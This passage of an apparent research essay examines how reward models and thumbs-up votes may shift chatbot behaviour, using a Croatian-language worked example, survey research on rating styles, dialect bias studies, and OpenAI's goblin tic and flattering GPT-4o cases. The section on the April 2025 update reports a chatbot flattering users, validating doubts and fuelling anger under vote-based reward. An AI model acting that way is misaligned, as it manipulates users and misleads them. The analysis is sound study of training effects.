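English replies can become more common quickly if training keeps only the highest-scoring reply. Han and colleagues repeatedly drew four replies per prompt and updated the model on the one that scored highest. Suppose a developer did this in the Croatian example, and an English reply won whenever at least one of the four was in English. English would go from 1% of replies to 3.9% after one round, 15% after two, 47% after three and 92% after four. These figures leave out Meta's KL penalty and all differences in quality between replies, both of which would slow the shift. A small penalty on Croatian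 would work as fast as a large one if it was enough to make an English reply score highest.

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a correction for a related problem. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up votes will be about writing and most thumbs-down votes will be about coding. The correction estimates how common each kind of prompt is among the thumbs-up votes relative to the thumbs-down votes, and weights each thumbs-down vote by the ratio for its kind of prompt.

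Suppose that Croatian makes up 2% of the rated conversations in the worked example and English the rest. Croatian prompts then account for 1.3% of the thumbs-up votes but 4.9% of the thumbs-down votes. Each Croatian thumbs-down is weighted by the ratio of those two shares, about 0.26, compared with 1.04 for an English one. The weighted votes have the same proportion of thumbs-up to thumbs-down in both languages, so the gap of 1.386 disappears, but they can still show which Croatian replies people liked best. Jung and colleagues had tasks such as writing and coding in mind, but their method estimates the ratio from the text of the prompt, so it can easily pick up differences in language too.

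### Unpaired votes without a separate reward model

*KTO* (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model directly on replies labelled good or bad. The reward for a reply is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its probability before training. Training raises this reward for good replies and lowers it for bad ones, measured against a reference point that all the examples in a small batch share. Croatian and English replies in the same batch therefore share a reference point, although their raters may have different standards.

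This can cause a shift even without an explicit penalty on Croatian. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend weighting the labels so that the good examples together count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. In the worked example, 79% of all votes are thumbs-up, so a developer would have to count each thumbs-down as almost four thumbs-up votes to give the two kinds equal total weight. The upward and downward pushes on English replies then nearly cancel at the start of training. For Croatian replies, half the votes push up with a weight of 1 and half push down with a weight of almost 4, for a net push of about -1.4 per vote.

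The liked and disliked Croatian replies all open with Croatian words, so the net push makes the model less likely to open in Croatian. The lost probability goes to other openings, including English ones. With equal weights for every vote, the net push on Croatian replies would be zero, so in this case the shift comes from choosing the weights for all languages together. Choosing them separately for each language would remove the shift. The calculation covers only the first update, and the push weakens as the disliked replies become less likely.

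### What happens if the developer keeps only the good conversations?

A developer could also use the votes as a filter, by fine-tuning the model on conversations that got a thumbs-up and discarding the rest. With Croatian at 2% of rated conversations and the same approval rates as before, the share of Croatian in the filtered data is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.8} \approx 1.3\%$$

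Croatian has lost more than a third of its share, so the model gets less practice in it, and its Croatian may improve more slowly or get worse. But the remaining Croatian conversations still pair Croatian questions with Croatian answers, so the filtering does not train the model to answer Croatian questions in English.

The filter could even help keep the model replying in Croatian. Suppose 1% of the replies to Croatian prompts are in English and Croatian speakers give only 20% of those a thumbs-up. After filtering, only 0.4% of the replies are in English, so training the model to imitate them would make it use English less often.

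Repeating the filter wouldn't necessarily make Croatian disappear either. Users decide which language to write in, so the next batch of conversations would again start at about 2% Croatian. The share would keep falling only if Croatian speakers left because the replies had become worse, or if the developer filtered the remaining data again instead of collecting new conversations. In the second case, Croatian would fall to about 0.2% after five rounds at the same approval rates.

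A filter on thumbs-up votes could therefore plausibly explain why a chatbot's Croatian slowly gets worse, but not why it would suddenly stop replying in Croatian. A penalty on Croatian replies explains a sudden stop better, because even a modest penalty has a large effect when beta is small.

### What does a low rating mean?

Croatian speakers may have a stricter response style. In the worked example, the Croatian replies would then be as good as the English ones, but Croatian speakers would demand more before pressing thumbs-up. Switching to English would not make them happier, since they would judge English replies just as strictly. The developer should correct for the strictness, for example by comparing each vote with the usual votes of the same group.

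The Croatian replies may also be worse. If they are, the low ratings are accurate, and correcting for strict raters would hide a real fault from the developer. OpenAI leans towards this kind of explanation when it writes that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". But a reward model that penalises Croatian text pushes the chatbot to avoid the language instead of writing it better. This doesn't help people who write in Croatian, who want better Croatian replies and in some cases cannot read the language the chatbot would switch to.

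Meta had a similar problem with refusals. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Users did dislike these refusals, but training the model to stop refusing would have been the wrong response. Removing such examples from the training data helped only slightly, so they relied on a separate reward for safety.

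Croatian speakers might also give lower ratings because they want different things from English speakers, such as shorter answers or a more formal tone. Some might even prefer English for programming questions, because the documentation and error messages are in English. A developer should then adapt the replies to these preferences, which could include answering programming questions in English for the people who want it. Switching to English would still be wrong for a Croatian speaker who asks for help with a tax form.

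All three explanations fit the same 50% approval rate, and more than one can be true. To separate strictness from quality, a developer could ask bilingual people to rate replies in both languages. If they rate Croatian and English replies equally, the original gap probably came from the raters. If they rate the Croatian replies lower, those replies are probably worse, or at least suit these readers less. But bilingual raters may not be typical of Croatian speakers, and they may be more forgiving of English. To learn whether people wanted different things, the developer would have to ask them why they voted as they did.

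### What happens when developers pool raters who differ?

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general theory of such problems. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's ratings but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. Without this information, a reward model has to combine everyone's ratings into a single score for each reply.

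The paper proves that reward models trained on paired comparisons rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the average probability that it beats the others. This score reflects how many people prefer a reply, but largely not how much they care. In the paper's example, a chatbot for college applicants asks its users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which does great harm to the few who need it.

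The same could happen with language when the prompt does not show which language the user wants. Suppose a prompt contains only computer code. Of the raters, 80% slightly prefer an explanation in English, which is worth 1 point to them, and the other 20% need one in Croatian, which is worth 10 points to them. An explanation in the other language is worth nothing to either group. The Croatian reply has the higher average value, at 2 points compared with 0.8, but the English reply wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores the English reply 1.386 points higher. Pairing cannot help because all the raters answered honestly and none were harsh.

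Collecting more comparisons would not always help either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if relevant differences between raters are hidden, no method can recover the average value of the replies in every case, even from unlimited comparisons. Comparisons don't show how much people care about the difference between two replies. Fitting numerical ratings by least squares would recover the average value if the ratings measured value on a common scale. But a 6 out of 10 from a strict person may mean the same as an 8 from a generous one, a problem that comparisons avoid.

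The theory also covers cases where pooling is harmless. If the hidden differences affect every reply like the same kind of random noise, the reward model will usually rank replies by their average value. Similarly, with thumbs votes, if the mix of strict and generous raters is the same for every kind of reply, strictness lowers all approval rates, but better replies still score higher than worse ones. This condition fails across languages because most people can only rate replies in the languages they read.

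KTO has a related weakness in that it favours the majority by default when people disagree about the same reply. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that this conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that feedback from an unrepresentative group may make a model less useful to everyone else. But single votes are cheap to collect, which makes it easier to gather feedback from groups usually under-represented and to offer different models to different users.

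Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden differences between raters by training reward models to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. They tested these models on a dataset in which some raters had judged replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores when they trained only on the helpfulness judgements and 77% when they trained only on the harmlessness judgements. The figure fell to 53% on the combined data, which correctly indicated that the raters had applied different standards.

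The method would probably not detect that the Croatian raters in the example are stricter. It looks for replies that people disagree about, but English and Croatian speakers never rate the same replies. The 50% approval rate would look like an ordinary feature of Croatian text until someone who reads both languages rated replies in both.

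## Do ratings differ between communities, and do reward models inherit the difference?

The worked example assumed that Croatian speakers rate chatbot replies more strictly than English speakers do. Decades of survey research on how people in different countries use rating scales make such a difference plausible, but we can't tell from that research how large the difference would be for votes on a chatbot. The evidence on reward models is more direct, because researchers can give a model the same reply in two dialects and compare the scores.

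### Do people in some countries rate more strictly?

The response style closest to strictness is disacquiescence, a tendency to disagree whatever the question. The opposite tendency, to agree, is called acquiescence. Some people also favour the ends of a scale, and others the middle. Thumbs feedback has no middle option, but users can leave a reply unrated, so people who would choose the middle option on a questionnaire may not appear in the data. A country's thumbs-down rate could then mostly reflect its more opinionated users.

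*What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarises Harzing's 2006 study of 26 countries. People in Northern and Western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than people in Southern Europe and most of Latin America. Japan had the least agreement and the most disagreement of any country in the study. Within Eastern Europe, people in Russia and Poland disagreed often, while Bulgaria and Lithuania showed the opposite pattern. The summary gives no result for Croatia, and its region isn't enough to predict which pattern it would follow.

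Country averages can also hide differences between communities. In Malaysia, the response styles of ethnic Chinese respondents generally fell between those of Malays and those of people in China and Hong Kong. A reward model that receives only text would learn the habits of whoever writes in a language, which may be one community within a country or people across several countries.

Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), in *Response styles in marketing research*, used large, representative samples of consumers from 11 European Union countries. Croatia was not among them, as it joined the EU only in 2013. They found that response styles, such as a habit of agreeing, shifted scores systematically. The shift depended partly on how many questions were reverse-scored, meaning that agreement lowers the score. If half the questions are reverse-scored, a habit of agreeing raises the score on one half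 and lowers it on the other, so the effects tend to cancel. Thumbs feedback has no reverse-scored version, so a habit of approving or disapproving always shifts ratings in the same direction.

*Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) reports the size of the differences. The researchers asked 1,965 undergraduates how important 18 features of a job were to them, on a 5-point scale, and later asked 1,714 MBA students about 29 features on a 7-point scale. Both groups came from the same 16 countries, again without Croatia. The F-values in the table compare the variation between countries with the variation among people in the same country. If countries did not differ, F would be about 1.

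| Type of answer | Share, 5-point scale | Share, 7-point scale | F, 5-point scale | F, 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 67.9% | 71.5% | 15.4 | 11.1 |
| Disagreeing | 10.3% | 14.6% | 21.4 | 14.0 |
| At either end of the scale | 28.2% | 23.2% | 11.0 | 6.3 |
| In the middle | 21.2% | 13.2% | 6.8 | 2.1 |

Countries differed most in how often students disagreed. The comparison used only questionnaires in students' native languages, which would leave roughly 1,000 questionnaires on the 5-point scale. With a sample of that size, an F of 21.4 means that country accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how often students disagreed.

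The finer scale reduced the differences in middle answers much more than the differences in agreeing and disagreeing. The surplus of agreement over disagreement was almost the same on both scales, 57.6 percentage points on the first and 56.9 on the second. Replacing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a five-star or ten-point scale would therefore probably not remove national differences in how strictly people rate.

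Ranking would remove differences in how generous or harsh raters are. The MBA students also read short management problems and picked the best three of seven solutions. Everyone had to award one first, one second and one third place, so nobody could be generous or harsh overall. Their choices still differed by country. Students from Britain, Ireland, Canada and the United States chose similarly, for example, which matches how earlier research on cultural regions grouped those countries. Paired comparisons of chatbot replies should likewise remove differences in harshness but keep differences in preference.

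### Is the difference a habit or an opinion?

Students who call every feature of a job important may tend to agree with everything, or they may care a lot about their jobs. Researchers often standardise the answers, for example by subtracting each person's average, but Harzing and colleagues warn that this can also remove true differences.

Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research*, tried to isolate the habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements by comparing answers across largely unrelated measures. If people in a country agree with everything, the country should score high on anxiety, fairness at work and good leadership alike. They took national averages on 18 measures and calculated the correlation for each of the 153 pairs. The mean correlation was 0.096, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.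 If a national habit of agreeing were the only thing connecting the measures and affected them all equally, it would account for about 10% of the variation between countries on each measure.

The paper describes the effect as small but consistent, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.046 to 0.146. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the pairs as independent even though each measure appears in 17 of them. The estimate may also be too low, because some measures, such as anxiety and self-esteem, are near opposites. Real differences between countries would lower the correlation between them and hide part of the habit.

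This result is compatible with the much larger differences among the students. The students were asked only about work, so a country's high average could combine a habit of agreeing with real enthusiasm for the job features in the questions. Fischer and colleagues found the same weakness in some earlier measures of acquiescence. One was the average importance that people in a country gave to 55 values. It correlated at 0.70 with how far workers felt obliged to stay with their employer, which suggests that it partly measured motivation or social pressure.

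Fischer and colleagues combined the measures into one index for 41 countries and found that agreement was higher in poorer and less democratic countries. The index had a correlation of -0.39 with national income and -0.63 with one index of democracy. They speculate that agreeing may be a form of compliance. If so, the pattern might be weaker in votes on a chatbot's replies, because a private vote may involve less pressure to comply than a questionnaire handed out at work.

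Slightly stricter rating would have little effect in the worked example. If strictness lowered Croatian approval from 80% to 77%, an even split of the gap at a beta of 0.1 would raise the share of English replies from 1% to only 2.4%. The large shifts in that example came from a drop in approval to 50%, which is a lot to attribute to response style alone.

National habits in answering questionnaires may not carry over to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that differences between nations were not stable when the format of the questions changed. People in a country where disagreement is common on a 5-point scale might therefore not be strict when giving thumbs ratings. To find out, someone would have to study thumbs ratings directly.

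Researchers still disagree about corrections for response style. Sorokowski and colleagues had reported a curved relationship between a country's level of development and how strongly its people say they experience romantic love. In *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, Ulitzsch and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data and found that adjusting for extreme answers can vastly change the conclusions. In their reply, Sorokowski and Kowal (2024) agree that response styles can introduce bias. Ulitzsch and colleagues recommend trying several corrections, because nobody can tell from the data which one is best. That advice would also suit a developer who wants to adjust votes by country, since each correction could produce a different reward model.

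### What do ratings of chatbots add?

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk et al., 2024) contains ratings of chatbot replies by 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers. They came from 75 countries, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data. Each participant wrote a prompt, rated replies from up to four models, and continued the conversation with the one they rated highest. They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100.

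The slider measures strictness better than a comparison would, and every rating is linked to the rater's profile, so a researcher could in principle estimate how much of the variation in scores lies between countries. But participants chose their own topics, so a country's low average could reflect harder questions instead of stricter rating.

Most national samples are also small. The British and American samples, which match each country's census on age, gender and ethnicity, were designed to have 300 people each. That leaves about 900 people for 73 other countries, an average of about 12 each. If people's average scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average for a country with 12 people would have a margin of error of about 8.5 points, enough to hide a moderate difference in strictness.

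PRISM also provides little evidence about how Croatians rate Croatian replies, because its participants spoke English. It may understate differences between countries, since Harzing and colleagues report from earlier research that people from different countries answer more alike in English than in their native languages. They suggest that people may adapt to the culture of the language or lack the confidence to give decisive answers in it. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset from several countries, criticises PRISM for being heavily skewed towards the West and having too few people per country to train country-specific models.

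Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that 66% of the comparisons in the Community Alignment dataset are in languages other than English, and name Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi. At least ten people judged replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can separate disagreement between people from differences between prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately generated candidate replies that differ from one another. They argue that models' usual replies are too similar to give people with different preferences a meaningful choice.

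For India and Brazil, the new datasets are much larger than PRISM. PLURAL filtered the Community Alignment data to prompts that participants had written themselves, which left 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil. PLURAL's own dataset has about 18,000 rows for each country. But a rater's strictness cancels out when they compare replies, so adding more comparisons would not show whether Indians rate more harshly than Brazilians. Comparisons are better suited to showing whether the two groups want different replies.

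The Croatian story relies on a difference between the thumbs-down rates of Croatian users and everyone else, but none of these datasets contains those rates, and Ciklopea does not give them either. A company could test the story by publishing its vote counts by country and language, along with the number of unrated replies. Counts for Croatian speakers who use the chatbot in English would help to distinguish stricter rating from poor replies in Croatian.

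### Who has done the rating?

For much of the history of reward training, few of the ratings came from ordinary users. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgements of about 40 contractors. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) notes that most of them were English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. In a group this small, one person's taste can look like a national preference, and a language with few speakers is unlikely to be represented at all.

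OpenAI reported who the contractors were, but Ryan and colleagues write that most human preference datasets published since then do not describe their raters. Anyone who wants to know whether a reward model learned a community's habits therefore has no record of which communities took part.

Ryan and colleagues examined four open chat models, three of which were trained on preference judgements from GPT-4 rather than people. A bias in those three could still come indirectly from human raters, because people's ratings had helped to train GPT-4.

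### Do reward models score some varieties lower?

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American English, which they call African American Language. They started with RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt has a better and a worse reply, and removed the programming questions, which left 1,843 examples in mainstream American English. They then converted these into African American English using ten grammar rules and ten rules for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

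A good reward model should score the better reply higher in both mainstream and African American English. All 17 models did this less often in African American English. Their accuracy was four percentage points lower on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model scored the refusal higher when the text was in mainstream English, but scored the reply that revealed the PIN higher when the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

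Mire and colleagues also compared each model's scores for the same replies in the two varieties. To make the models comparable, they divided each model's average difference by the spread in its scores. Every model scored mainstream English higher on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 on this measure. By a common rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one.

In another test they varied the prompt and the reply separately, so the data includes the combination missing from the Croatian example, a prompt in one variety with a reply in the other. When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 models still scored the mainstream reply higher, by an average of 0.57, compared with 0.62 when the prompt was in mainstream English.

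These two averages give a rough estimate of how much the reward models value a reply that matches the prompt. Suppose a reward model subtracts $l$ for a reply in African American English and adds $m$ for a match. The mainstream reply then leads by $l - m$ after a prompt in African American English and by $l + m$ after a mainstream one:

$$l - m = 0.57, \qquad l + m = 0.62$$

This gives $l \approx 0.59$ and $m \approx 0.03$, so the penalty is about twenty times the bonus for matching. A matching bonus could have protected Croatian in the worked example, but one this small offers almost no protection. The bonus may be larger for whole languages, since replying in the wrong language is a more obvious fault than replying in the wrong dialect.

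The results on human-written texts go against the hypothesis. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 texts in African American English, mostly tweets, alongside mainstream versions that people had written. Nine models scored the African American English texts higher, six scored the mainstream versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. The differences were mostly smaller than before.

The reward models may have been reacting to the artificial translation. African American English speakers studying linguistics rated the results of the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. One translated reply contains "uploat" for "upload", and a reward model might lower the score for what looks like a typing error, whatever the dialect. A useful control would add the same number of meaningless misspellings to the mainstream texts and measure how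 far their scores fall.

The test on human-written text is also inconclusive, because tweets differ from chatbot replies and the tweets had no prompts, so Mire and colleagues had to leave the prompt blank. They suggest having African American English speakers write pairs of texts in the format that reward models normally receive. Until someone does this, the evidence of a penalty is consistent for machine-translated text but mixed for human-written text.

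The experiment also doesn't trace the penalty to raters. Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the data used to train the reward models, and suggest that this partly explains the drop in accuracy. People who dislike the dialect may also have given it low ratings, but to test this, researchers would have to train otherwise identical reward models on ratings from different groups. To see whether the penalty changes how chatbots write, they would also have to train chatbots against the reward models.

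It isn't obvious that a chatbot should match the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Some speakers may want a chatbot to understand their dialect without imitating it. A reward model's preference for standard English replies would then be partly correct, but its lower accuracy on dialect text would still be a fault.

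*M-RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models in 23 languages and found that they also performed significantly worse in languages other than English. They did better in languages with more training resources. They also did better where the translation was better, so part of the gap may come from the translated test questions, as with the dialect.

A reward model could judge Croatian replies less accurately than English ones, even ranking them almost at random, and still give both the same average score. In the formula for the optimum, the effect on Croatian's share would depend on how widely the scores vary. A few undeservedly high scores would raise the share, while scores bunched around the average would lower it. To test for a penalty on Croatian itself, a researcher would have to compare the scores of equally good replies in both languages, as Mire and colleagues did for dialects.

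### Does the chatbot inherit the reward model's preferences?

Ryan and colleagues compared nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families before supervised fine-tuning, after it, and after preference tuning, the stage that uses ratings. This helps show at which stage a gap appears.

One study tested how well models understand English dialects, using transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian. The model read each conversation up to the correct guess and had to name the word. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model got about 5% right and the Mistral model about 8%, with little difference between the dialects. The table shows how many percentage points Mistral gained from two versions of supervised fine-tuning.

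| Fine-tuned model | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

While the models were learning to imitate example replies, their results improved for every dialect, but most for American English. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.1. Preference tuning then changed much less, so most of the gap appeared before any preference ratings were used. Preference tuning significantly improved the American English result in one model, Zephyr, but its effects were not significant in another, Starling.

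The small initial gap may be misleading, because a model that fails more than 90% of the time can't do much worse on one dialect than on another. The model may already have understood American English better but been unable to follow the game's instructions, in which case fine-tuning revealed a gap that came from pretraining. The game also tests only whether a model understands a dialect, so a wider gap doesn't mean the model writes that dialect less often.

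The evidence mostly suggests that training chat models for English speakers does not make them worse in other languages. Ryan and colleagues tested nine languages and found that models improved in most of them. On a reading comprehension test, models did not get significantly worse in any language. But on a test that asked models to find an answer in a passage, Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine languages, and every chat model got worse in Bengali, by 0.8% to 12.7%.

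They attribute this pattern to the example replies used in fine-tuning. About 13% of the examples for one of the models, Tülu, were in languages other than English, although its developers had meant to build an English chatbot. But only 71 of its roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali. Zephyr's examples were 99.9% English and included no Bengali. So when a model gets worse at a language after training, a shortage of examples is a serious alternative explanation to harsh ratings.

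Tuning also brought the models' answers to opinion questions closer to Americans' answers. Ryan and colleagues used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers agreed with Nigerians' slightly more than with Americans', by 2.5 percentage points. After tuning, they agreed more with Americans', by 3.5 points. Agreement with Americans also grew relative to agreement with Jordanians and Chinese people, but the change relative to Germans and Australians was not significant.

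The clearest evidence on whether reward models inherit differences between communities comes from opinions about countries. Ryan and colleagues took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had Starling's reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it scored "the USA" higher than every other answer except "Morocco". For the countries that Americans had rated in a 2017 Gallup poll, the reward model's ranking correlated with the Americans' ranking at 0.93. GPT-4 had supplied the preference judgements for Starling, so the reward model could have picked up this ranking without any American raters.

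The chatbot trained against this reward model did not inherit its ranking of countries, and ranked them much as other models built on Mistral did. Ryan and colleagues conclude that if preference tuning doesn't include questions about countries, the reward model's ranking of them does not affect the chatbot. They measured the chatbot's ranking by how predictable each answer was to the model, which may differ from what it would write.

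If the same is true of language, a penalty on Croatian would matter mainly when some training prompts are in Croatian or could lead to a Croatian reply. A developer that tuned its chatbot only on English prompts could see little effect even if its reward model were severely biased against Croatian. Tuning on real users' prompts would be riskier, since some would be in Croatian.

### Scoring a dialect and judging its speakers

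*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) examined whether language models are biased against people who speak a dialect, which is a separate question from whether the dialect itself gets a low score. The study paired sentences from seven dialects, including Alemannic and Bavarian, with standard German versions, and tested which traits the models associated with the speakers and what decisions the models made about them. All the models tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives, and their decisions showed the same bias.

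The bias was stronger when a prompt explicitly called someone a dialect speaker than when it only included text in dialect. Earlier research on other groups had found the opposite, with models showing little bias when a prompt named the group. A reward model usually scores replies from their wording alone, without such a label.

Either problem can occur without the other. A chatbot could reply in fluent Bavarian and still recommend a Bavarian speaker for a worse job. Another could treat all job applicants alike but never write Bavarian, because a reward model scored its Bavarian replies low. Only the second problem would be a language-use shift, which Bui and colleagues did not test for.

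## Has a reward signal been shown to change how a deployed chatbot writes?

OpenAI has twice traced a change in how ChatGPT writes to the rewards it used in training. A reward for playful writing made the chatbot mention goblins, and a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably helped make it flatter users. Both cases are far better documented than the loss of Croatian, although neither involved a change of language.

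### How did goblins get into ChatGPT?

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's replies for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time.

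Mentions of the creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found most of them in replies that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation, included the sentence "You must undercut pretension through playful use of language." Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in others.

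OpenAI suspected the training because the word "goblin" had become more common from one release to the next. Otherwise, the instruction to be playful might have explained the goblins by itself. Using Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI compared replies written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score replies with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

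OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but as training went on, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the instruction as with it. Suppose both rates rose tenfold, from 1 reply in 100 to 1 in 10 with the instruction, and from 1 in 7,800 to 1 in 780 without it. Replies without the instruction make up 97.5% of all replies, so they would contain a third of all goblin mentions despite their lower rate.

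The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers reuse replies that a model wrote during training as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If a reward has made goblins more common in those replies, the next model learns to mention goblins by imitation, even if nothing rewards it for that. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

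GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training started before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI does not say how much of the increase came from the reused examples, or whether GPT-5.5's training still included the reward.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction suppresses the words without changing the model's tendency to use them. OpenAI also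 published a command that removes it.

### How strong is the evidence against the Nerdy reward?

In the goblin case, OpenAI named the models, counted how often the words appeared in real use and identified a reward that favoured those words. Nobody has done any of this for Croatian. The most valuable step was comparing replies to the same task, because a reward can change what a model writes only by scoring some replies to a prompt above others. Equivalent evidence for Croatian would show that a reward signal scored Croatian replies below English replies to the same prompts.

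The 76.2% figure is harder to interpret, because OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that fits is 21, with outputs that mention the creatures scoring higher in 16 of them. If mentioning the creatures had no effect on the score and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of the 21 would show higher scores about 1.3% of the time. Chance is a poor explanation, even though OpenAI looked at several reward signals, which made it more likely that one would stand out by chance. The reward that stood out belonged to the personality in which most of the goblins had already appeared.

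The reward probably did not create the habit. On the blog Ace Linguist (2026), a ChatGPT user reports finding "gremlin" in a conversation with GPT-4o from 23 November 2024 and "goblin" in one from 27 March 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1. Its April 2025 post about the flattering update described a choice of personalities as a future plan, so training for the Nerdy personality is unlikely to explain these early uses. One person's chat history can't show how common the words were. Still, a reward that amplified an existing habit would fit the theory, in which training multiplies the probabilities that a model already has.

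OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the Nerdy reward and counting its mentions of goblins, an experiment that would settle whether the reward caused them. The fall in March cannot answer that question because it followed the withdrawal of the personality and its instruction, not a change to the model's training. For later training, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the examples, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. It also reports no counts from a model trained after both changes.

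OpenAI also doesn't explain what produced the Nerdy scores. They could have come from a reward model trained on people's ratings or from another language model given a description of the personality. The case is therefore good evidence that a reward can spread a verbal habit beyond the setting where the reward applies, but it provides no evidence about differences between groups of users.

The goblin reward applied only to playful replies but then affected others, which adds to the earlier finding that the chatbot Starling did not inherit its reward model's ranking of countries. By analogy, a penalty that applied only in some Croatian conversations might also affect the rest.

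### What did thumbs feedback do in April 2025?

The flattering GPT-4o update is the documented case in which users' votes probably changed a chatbot's behaviour. According to OpenAI, the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions.

Along with the new reward based on thumbs votes, OpenAI's update included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI blames the flattery on the changes together weakening the primary reward signal. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and so "likely" amplified the shift. It also saw some cases in which memory made the flattery worse.

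Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no cause for concern, but none of them measured flattery. In an A/B test, a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the test results and launched the update because users had responded well.

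The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on thumbs votes. If training on votes teaches a model to please people in the moment, a test that counts votes will make the result look like an improvement. The test also included side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns, but flattery could skew these too, since users may choose flattering replies and return more often. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

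Two days after the update reached all users, OpenAI could tell that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. The rollback removed all the changes together, so it confirmed that the update was at fault but didn't show how much the votes had contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to train a version with every change except the thumbs reward, and it describes no such test.

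Even if the votes were the main cause, the April update shows only that they can change a chatbot's manner. A reward model that correctly predicted what users like would still have rewarded flattery, because users liked agreeable replies and voted for them. The update makes it more plausible that votes can outweigh other rewards, but it isn't an example of a reward model wrongly predicting what users will like, which is what happens in the worked example about Croatian.

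### Did raters teach chatbots to "delve"?

Outside researchers can't inspect ChatGPT's rewards, so the evidence about its best-known verbal tic is less direct. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found 21 words that became much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason, and that ChatGPT overused when asked to write abstracts. The table shows how often four of them occur per million words.

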